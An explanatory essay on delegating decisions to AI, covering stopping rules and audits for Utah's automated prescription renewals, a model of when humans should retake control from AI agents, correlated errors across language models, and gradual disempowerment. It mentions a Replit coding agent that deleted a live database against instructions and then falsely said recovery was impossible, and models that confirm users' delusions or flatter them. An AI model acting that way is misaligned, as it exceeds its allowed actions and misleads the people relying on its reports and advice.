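The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. This is a strong power, but officials must decide under pressure whether a particular injury is serious enough to justify using it. After an accident there is usually some reason to think it was exceptional, and the people who approved the handover have the most to lose by stopping it. Australian ministers defended Robodebt for almost three years after the first reports of false debts.

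A stopping rule fixed in advance reduces that temptation. It should specify which errors count, how many trigger a pause, who checks the count, and what happens during the pause. Usually the clinic would only need to go back to having a doctor approve each renewal, not abandon the software. Utah's rules stop a company from advancing if it misses a benchmark, but the agreement sets no number of errors at which doctors must resume checking renewals before patients get them.

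Choosing the number involves a trade-off. Suppose a clinic reviews 1,000 automatic renewals. It would accept software that makes one serious error per 1,000, and it wants to stop software that makes five:

| The clinic pauses after | Chance of pausing acceptable software | Chance of pausing dangerous software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 serious error | 63% | 99% |
| 2 serious errors | 26% | 96% |
| 3 serious errors | 8% | 88% |

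Pausing at the first error is right if an error could kill someone and a pause would do little harm. If each pause leaves thousands of patients waiting for tablets, the clinic might pause after two or three errors instead, and investigate every error in the meantime. But if the software renews a drug that isn't on the approved list, the clinic should stop it at once, even if it is the first error, because something is wrong with the system itself.

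### Audits and appeals

A stopping rule works only if someone finds the errors. In phase 3, Doctronic's physicians will review 5–10% of renewals, which should reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If ten serious errors occur in a month, a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance.

Auditors can improve these odds without reading more cases by sampling blood thinners more heavily than antihistamines. They can also look for signs of harm, such as hospital admissions soon after a renewal. Part of the sample should still be completely random, because the most dangerous faults may be in drugs nobody was worried about. The auditors should work for someone other than the vendor.

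The details of a review plan matter a lot. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase 2, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. With a 10% sample, doctors would have checked 350 cases by the end of phase 2 instead of 1,250. If they found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.86%, rather than 0.24%. The timing of reviews matters too, because doctors who review cases monthly may find a wrong renewal only after the patient has taken the drug for weeks, while Nolla's daily reviews could catch it before the second dose.

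Appeals find errors that audits miss, but mostly errors that the person affected notices. Doctronic's patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and those whose renewals the software refuses have a reason to ask, but a patient who receives a drug they should have stopped taking is unlikely to complain. The pharmacist may be the last person able to notice that mistake, so the agreement requires Doctronic to label AI renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a physician. Appeals can be much more useful in a benefits office or a court, where the person affected usually knows about the harm, especially if an appeal suspends the decision until someone has heard the case.

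Successful appeals should count towards the stopping rule. Australian officials corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal but kept using the method that had produced those debts.

Patients also need a remedy if they are injured. Doctronic said in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewal decisions from the cap. These changes would be fairer to patients and would give the company a financial reason to stop a faulty system before the state tells it to.

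### A model of when to take back control

A fixed number of errors treats two errors in one afternoon like two errors six months apart. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, built a mathematical model that takes timing into account. It concerns AI agents that work on a long project, such as a piece of software, where one mistake can lead to others. An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then rely on the misleading output. The model uses a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. With only one type of error, it looks like this:

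λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tₖ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of errors at time t, μ is the ordinary rate, tₖ is the time of each past error, and φ is the amount each error adds to the rate, which fades over time. Suppose an agent normally makes one error per 100 hours, and each error adds four to that rate, with the addition halving every five hours. The rate is then five per 100 hours just after an error, three after five hours and two after ten, if the agent makes no more errors.

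The supervisor chooses how much to check and how urgently to switch between human control and autonomous AI. Human control takes more resources than autonomous AI, and checking and each handoff also take effort. The best policy is to take over when recent errors have made further ones likely and return control when that risk has fallen.

Yan and colleagues first tested whether errors cluster. Models that included the history of errors predicted later errors better than models that left it out, both in records of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. The evidence is preliminary because the test on coding agents covered 78 sessions with only 52 errors, the labels were provisional, and the researchers had tried other versions of the analysis first.

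They then trained a program to make the supervisor's choices in a simulation. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout, on a measure that combined the quality of the work with its costs and risks. The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to more errors. When the project began under AI control, the program put people in charge 0.9% of the time if that effect was half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times standard strength.

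Raising the penalty for a handoff made the program leave control for longer with whichever side had started, so people had less control over projects that began with the AI and more over those that began with a person. This resembles the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, in which people keep an arrangement because it is hard to leave.

The model makes several assumptions that a clinic couldn't rely on:

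- The supervisor learns of errors promptly, whereas a wrong renewal may come to light months later or never.
- Checking makes further errors less likely. Research on code repair gives this some support, but Yan and colleagues did not measure it in their own data.
- People remain equally good at the work however long the AI has been doing it.
- Errors become more frequent during a bad period but not more severe.

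Renewals also differ from a coding project because a mistake about one patient doesn't usually cause a mistake about the next. But errors can cluster if they share a cause, such as a faulty update, so a clinic has good reason to increase its checks after an error and relax them gradually.

The model also can't serve as an emergency stop, because the supervisor sets how likely a handoff is in a given period, not the exact moment. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Restricting the agent's access to the database would have helped, but a policy for gradually taking back control would not.

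### Practising without the AI

Taking back control is easier for an organisation that has rehearsed it. The group of clinics with 100,000 renewals a year gets about 400 requests each working day, which would take its doctors 20 hours in total to handle. If the software fails for a week and nobody has time set aside for renewals, 2,000 patients will be waiting by the end of it. The clinics could switch the software off for one day every few months to see how long the queue gets and how many mistakes the doctors make. They could also ask patients to request renewals ten days before their tablets run out, so that a short outage doesn't leave anyone without medication.

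The clinics also need a plan for losing the vendor. Either Doctronic or the state may leave the Utah agreement at any time. Most of Doctronic's patients could go back to their usual doctor, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites a survey in which 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider. The service might help these people most, and they would have the fewest alternatives if it closed. Doctronic offers video visits with a doctor for $39, but patients would need another option if the company shut down.

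A clinic that buys such software should keep its own copy of the records and the right to undo a bad update. Someone on duty should be able to switch the software off without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee, and should know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

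## Judging the trend across society

A clinic can make a sound decision for its own patients and still add to a trend that harms people. Its own figures don't show what happens when every other clinic buys the same software, and it can do little about that alone.

Suppose 1,000 organisations can each save $1 million by handing a task to AI. Each handover also does $2 million of harm, spread evenly over all the organisations, for instance because fewer people learn a trade they all recruit from. Each organisation would gain $1 million from its own handover and bear only $2,000 of the harm it causes, so it goes ahead. Once all 1,000 have done so, each has gained $1 million and lost $2 million. If each handover did only $500,000 of harm, the same behaviour would leave them all better off, so the result depends on the size of the shared harm.

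### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject 1 in 100,000 suitable applicants (0.1⁵). If they all use one model that always gives the same answer about a given applicant, all five will reject 1 in 10. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with one model they all fall on the same people, who gain nothing by applying to the other four employers.

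Buying from different vendors helps only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. Suppose half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as an unusual career that every model misreads. About one suitable applicant in 20 is then rejected by all five employers, which is much closer to the result with a single model than with independent ones.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that an algorithm shared by employers can leave society worse off even if it is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement.

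### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Companies that compete on accuracy may therefore be making their models' remaining mistakes more similar.

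More recent models also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 frontier models in one pool got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong. That is far more than one would predict from the average similarity between pairs of models, so an average can hide the cases in which every safeguard fails at once. (A few of the 16 may have had a faulty answer key, which would make every good model look wrong.)

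Polling several models, a common precaution, doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and often outvoted those that got it right.

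A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that N equally reliable but correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between small models' errors when they made rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty estimates provide only as much information as about 1.65 independent ones (30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.591)).

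Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that forecast 568 real events. Earlier research puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But Spiro measured error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 would remain even if the models had reasoned independently.

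Other results are more encouraging. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of eight models correlated at 0.90 on average, but Claude's and Gemini's correlated at only 0.12. In Spiro's forecasts, the errors of older versions of these two had correlated at 0.74. A buyer therefore has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the kind of case it handles.

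Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how similarity between AI models is measured. Models may miss the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both miss the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the models' apparent similarity disappeared. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they examined only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found almost no similarity, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared once they added other companies' models.

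An applicant whom every model rejects is no better off if they all do so because her case is hard. But the reason affects the remedy, because replacing one of the models with a person won't help much if people find the same cases hard. Researchers could test whether they do by giving people those cases.

Shared errors are most dangerous when one AI checks another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that when two models are both wrong, the problem is visible only if their answers differ. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A clinic that has a second AI check its renewal software should therefore test how many of the software's known errors the second AI catches.

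### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) simulated hiring with language models and found that 17.3% of candidates got no interview from any employer. With base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, the share was 5.6%. The assistant models' choices were better for employers and top applicants, but the share of candidates shut out ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Discrimination in earlier hiring varied widely between firms, so an applicant could hope to find a fairer employer elsewhere.

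*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) offers some evidence from real hiring. It studied applicants whom employers assessed with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That figure is hard to interpret, because ten employers deciding independently and each rejecting 72% of applicants would produce about the same share. More encouragingly, every applicant would have been recommended by at least one of the vendor's models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) likewise notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, though training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

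*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument about whether it is unfair for every employer to reject the same person. She thinks people in this position could reasonably object to the whole system if an alternative with few drawbacks would shut out fewer people, rather than just different people. Critics reply that we should look at who ends up with a job. If the number of vacancies is fixed, somebody else gets the job the rejected applicant wanted.

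Kim and colleagues' simulation partly supports this reply. When all employers used the same model, successful applicants were more likely to get a job they really wanted, because they had several offers to choose from. Sending out many applications also made less difference. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied for one, but seven times as likely when employers chose at random. That helps people who have no time to apply everywhere. But the reply depends on there being a fixed number of places. It doesn't apply to medical diagnosis, for example, because no other patient benefits if every clinic's software misses the same disease.

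### The progress trap

Long before AI, people worried about solutions that work on a small scale but fail on a large one. Ronald Wright popularised the term "progress trap" in *A Short History of Progress* (2004). A society falls into one when its ingenuity creates a problem that it lacks the means or the will to solve, often because solving it would immediately reduce people's comfort or status. Stone Age hunters became so good at killing large animals that they wiped many of them out, leaving less to hunt for a larger population. In ancient Sumer, irrigation raised harvests but left salt in the soil, which eventually ruined the crops.

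The idea is better at explaining past collapses than at predicting new ones. Almost any successful technology creates some problem, and Wright's examples are societies that failed to solve theirs. Societies sometimes act in time. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering. It helped that scientists could measure the damage and manufacturers could make substitutes.

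Delegation can be judged partly by whether institutions measure people's unaided skill and keep enough people in practice. A country whose hospitals do both for their doctors could still take judgements back from AI. If hospitals do neither, they may learn of a problem only when nobody is left to do the work.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take this worry to its limit. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that seizes power. In theirs, people hand it over a little at a time:

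1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people's interests tolerably well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A tax office that employs 1,000 officers has to give orders that most of them will carry out.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need, and competition penalises any company or country that keeps people on.
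4. Institutions already have some incentives that conflict with people's interests, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than human staff would.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Those with economic power can influence politics and culture, and political and cultural changes affect the economy in turn.
6. People eventually have too little leverage left to regain their influence, and the loss becomes permanent.

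Robodebt was a small example of the second and third steps. Once averaging replaced the officers' checks, nobody had to look at a payslip before the government raised a debt.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to states that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive citizens losing some leverage, if those institutions are already in place.

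### Objections to the argument

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He observes that an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against him, but that societies rarely do this. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people, and thinks checks and balances will probably last.

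In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each company replaces its staff for its own reasons, without needing to coordinate with the others, as the 1,000 organisations did in the earlier example. Cowen's point about collusion therefore doesn't apply to their argument. His other point is stronger, because people have never steered the economy or culture as a whole. But people can still lose the partial influence they have, and societies may leave most individuals alone partly because they need so many of them.

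*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Few pensioners work, yet many governments still take care not to offend them, which shows that this power matters. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, much as managers can still sign off on decisions after software has taken over the judging. It also says that dependence needn't lead to disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims and the rules. The main question is whether voters could still make a government act against institutions that no longer needed them.

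*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might not notice or resist the change, because AI could reshape culture and so change what they want. This is possible but hard to test, because if contentment is treated as a sign that people's wants have been changed, no survey could count against the theory.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a wave of strikes or a new law could break the sequence at several points. Kulveit and colleagues have described a plausible mechanism, parts of which are already visible, but they haven't shown how likely it is to continue to the end.

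People may also delegate the checking of AI to AI. A model that did this work badly without reporting it could weaken the tests people rely on to decide what else to hand over.

### What people hand to a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a loss of influence in individual lives. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.) The team calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless it has one of these effects, so a driver who can no longer read a map is not disempowered by that alone.

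A chat log rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm:

| Type | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion, or supplies invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user lets the AI make many decisions in different parts of life |

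Claude models screened and rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three types, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two were rarer but still above one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe reality distortion would mean 76,000 cases a day. Moderate and severe cases of all types together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

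In one common pattern, the AI called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In another, it wrote a message that the user sent unchanged. Some users later said "it wasn't me" and regretted sending the message.

The rates are only approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" case could easily be a moderate one. Severe cases are also so rare that wrongly labelling one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe would produce the whole 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the screening missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and the researchers couldn't see what people did after closing the chat.

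There is also no human baseline. Friends often agree that an absent partner is a narcissist, but nobody has measured how often. The data come from one company's product and concern people's own lives, so they show little about how institutions make decisions about other people. The Stanford study of Claude conversations has the same limitation.

The rise in moderate and severe cases may be more worrying than how common they are now. In over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and a shift towards riskier topics explained only part of the rise. But the rise may also reflect a change in the kind of people who leave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in the AI.

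Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower than average only when users seemed to have acted on the AI's advice or judgement against their own values. A company that trains its models to win immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Competitors who did the same would have happier customers in the short run.

### The case for a healthy trend

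Most people in the world can't ring a good doctor or lawyer when they need one. Even in Utah, more than a fifth of adults have no regular doctor. For them, the alternative to AI advice is often a guess, a web search or no advice. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) focus mainly on the risks, but they accept that AI can bring expertise to people who couldn't afford it, improve poor decisions and show people options they would otherwise miss.

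Access to expertise also gives people power, which the argument about disempowerment tends to leave out. Someone who received a Robodebt letter in 2017 had to work out alone why the debt was wrong, or find a lawyer. A current chatbot could probably use the letter and a few payslips to explain why averaging their income didn't prove they owed money, and then draft the appeal. If enough people had appealed with that kind of help in the first month, the scheme would have been much harder for ministers to defend.

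The argument that delegation saves lives is strongest for driving. About 40,000 people die in American traffic each year. If driverless cars did a quarter of the driving and halved the death rate on those trips, about 5,000 fewer people would die each year. Nobody has yet shown that they halve the death rate, but Waymo's large reduction in serious injuries makes it plausible. On those assumptions, each year of unnecessary delay would lead to about 5,000 avoidable deaths. AI incident databases would not include these deaths, because a person was driving, so the public record makes delegation look worse than it is.

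Medicine offers similar gains. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings, although the effect on deaths is still unknown. The renewal software in the earlier example would injure fewer patients than doctors do.

Delegation also saves time, such as the 5,000 hours a year that the group of clinics would no longer spend on renewals. Doctors could use those hours for patients with difficult cases, which need the kind of thinking that Masley expects machines to make room for. But doctors could also lose their jobs or get more forms to sign. Managers decide how the time is used, and there is little evidence yet about what they choose.

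Even shared AI errors look less alarming when compared with the errors human experts have shared. For decades, doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. Parents who sought a second opinion would usually have heard the same advice. Evidence against it was available by about 1970, but national campaigns to change it began only around 1990. A vendor can correct a shared AI model everywhere in a day, though a bad update would spread just as fast.

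Spiro's results also suggest that the models learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors already varied by topic in a similar way to the models' errors, though with only five topics this may be chance. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had since influenced the human forecasts. But the study could easily have missed a small effect, and the forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were experts and more accurate.

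### Relative to what, and for whom

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno would ask what any delegation is being compared with and who gains or loses from it. They add that the answer depends on the surrounding institutions and on how people's behaviour changes over time. These are better questions than whether AI advice is good, because the same software can give an extra opinion to a patient who has a doctor but be the only opinion available to one who doesn't.

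Suppose a country has a million patients who need regular tablets. Doctors look after 800,000 of them and harm five in every 1,000. The other 200,000 have no doctor, and 20 in every 1,000 come to harm because they miss their tablets or take the wrong ones. Software would harm eight in every 1,000, so it is worse than a doctor but much better than nothing:

| Patients harmed | Before | Software for everyone | Software only for those without a doctor |
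|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 with a doctor | 4,000 | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| 200,000 without | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Total | 8,000 | 8,000 | 5,600 |

If the software replaces doctors everywhere, the national total doesn't change, although four-fifths of patients are worse off and the rest are much better off. Offering it only to people who have no doctor is the best of the three options. But clinics save the most money by replacing their doctors, so they may not choose the best option unless somebody pays them to. If the software harmed only three in 1,000, everyone would gain from the switch, and keeping doctors on routine renewals would need a justification other than the software's errors.

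The baseline of unaided human judgement may also become harder to measure. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that people increasingly form their judgements with AI, and that developers then train new models on what those people write and do. Old data can't fill the gap, because it doesn't show how people today would judge without AI. An organisation that wants to know how its staff decide unaided should measure it soon.

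Most of the studies Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite measured what people say they do or would be willing to do, and the two don't claim that delegation is already widespread. They expect people's decisions to become most alike where a few models dominate, the models give similar advice and users have no other experts to turn to. Researchers could test that prediction by comparing places that differ in these respects.

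### Signs of a healthy or unhealthy trend

These indicators would help tell the two apart. The indicator on major decisions draws on measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, and the others follow from the evidence on shared errors, skill and reversibility.

| What to measure | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the people affected, by group | Better than before, including for those who were worst off | Better on average, worse for people who can't go elsewhere |
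| People whom every provider refuses | Few, and a person reviews their cases | A growing share, concentrated in some groups |
| Overlap between the errors of the models in use | Low enough for a second opinion to help | High, especially between a system and its checker |
| Staff's unaided skill at tasks they may have to take over | Stable | Falling, or nobody tests it |
| Time from the first credible report of harm to a pause | Days or weeks | Years, as with Robodebt |
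| Successful appeals | They change the rule | They change only the individual case |
| Access to a human decision | Open to anyone who asks | Open to those who can pay |
| Major decisions and spending that AI controls without supervision | People can still explain and change the aims | Nobody can, although people still sign |
| Users' opinion of the AI's advice | Still good months later | Good at once, regretful later |

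The indicators will sometimes conflict, and the most important conflict is between results and reversibility. Results are good in the early stages of a progress trap. Sumerian farmers had better harvests for a long time, and anyone tracking only harvests would have missed the salt building up in the soil. If patients' results improve while unaided skill falls and pauses take longer, a health ministry should slow down even though nobody has yet come to harm. There is little reason to slow down if results improve and hospitals can still switch the software off without trouble.

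AI researchers are paying little attention to some of these measures. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health, none of them about deskilling. A keyword search misses some papers, and medical journals publish work on deskilling, but the people who build these systems seem to be leaving most of that research to others.

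No employer or clinic can see whether all the others have refused the same person, so some of these measurements need a regulator. New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms. A regulator could run the same few thousand test applications through every hiring product and count the suitable applicants whom all of them reject. It could do the same with medical records and diagnostic software, and repeat both tests each year to see whether the numbers are rising.
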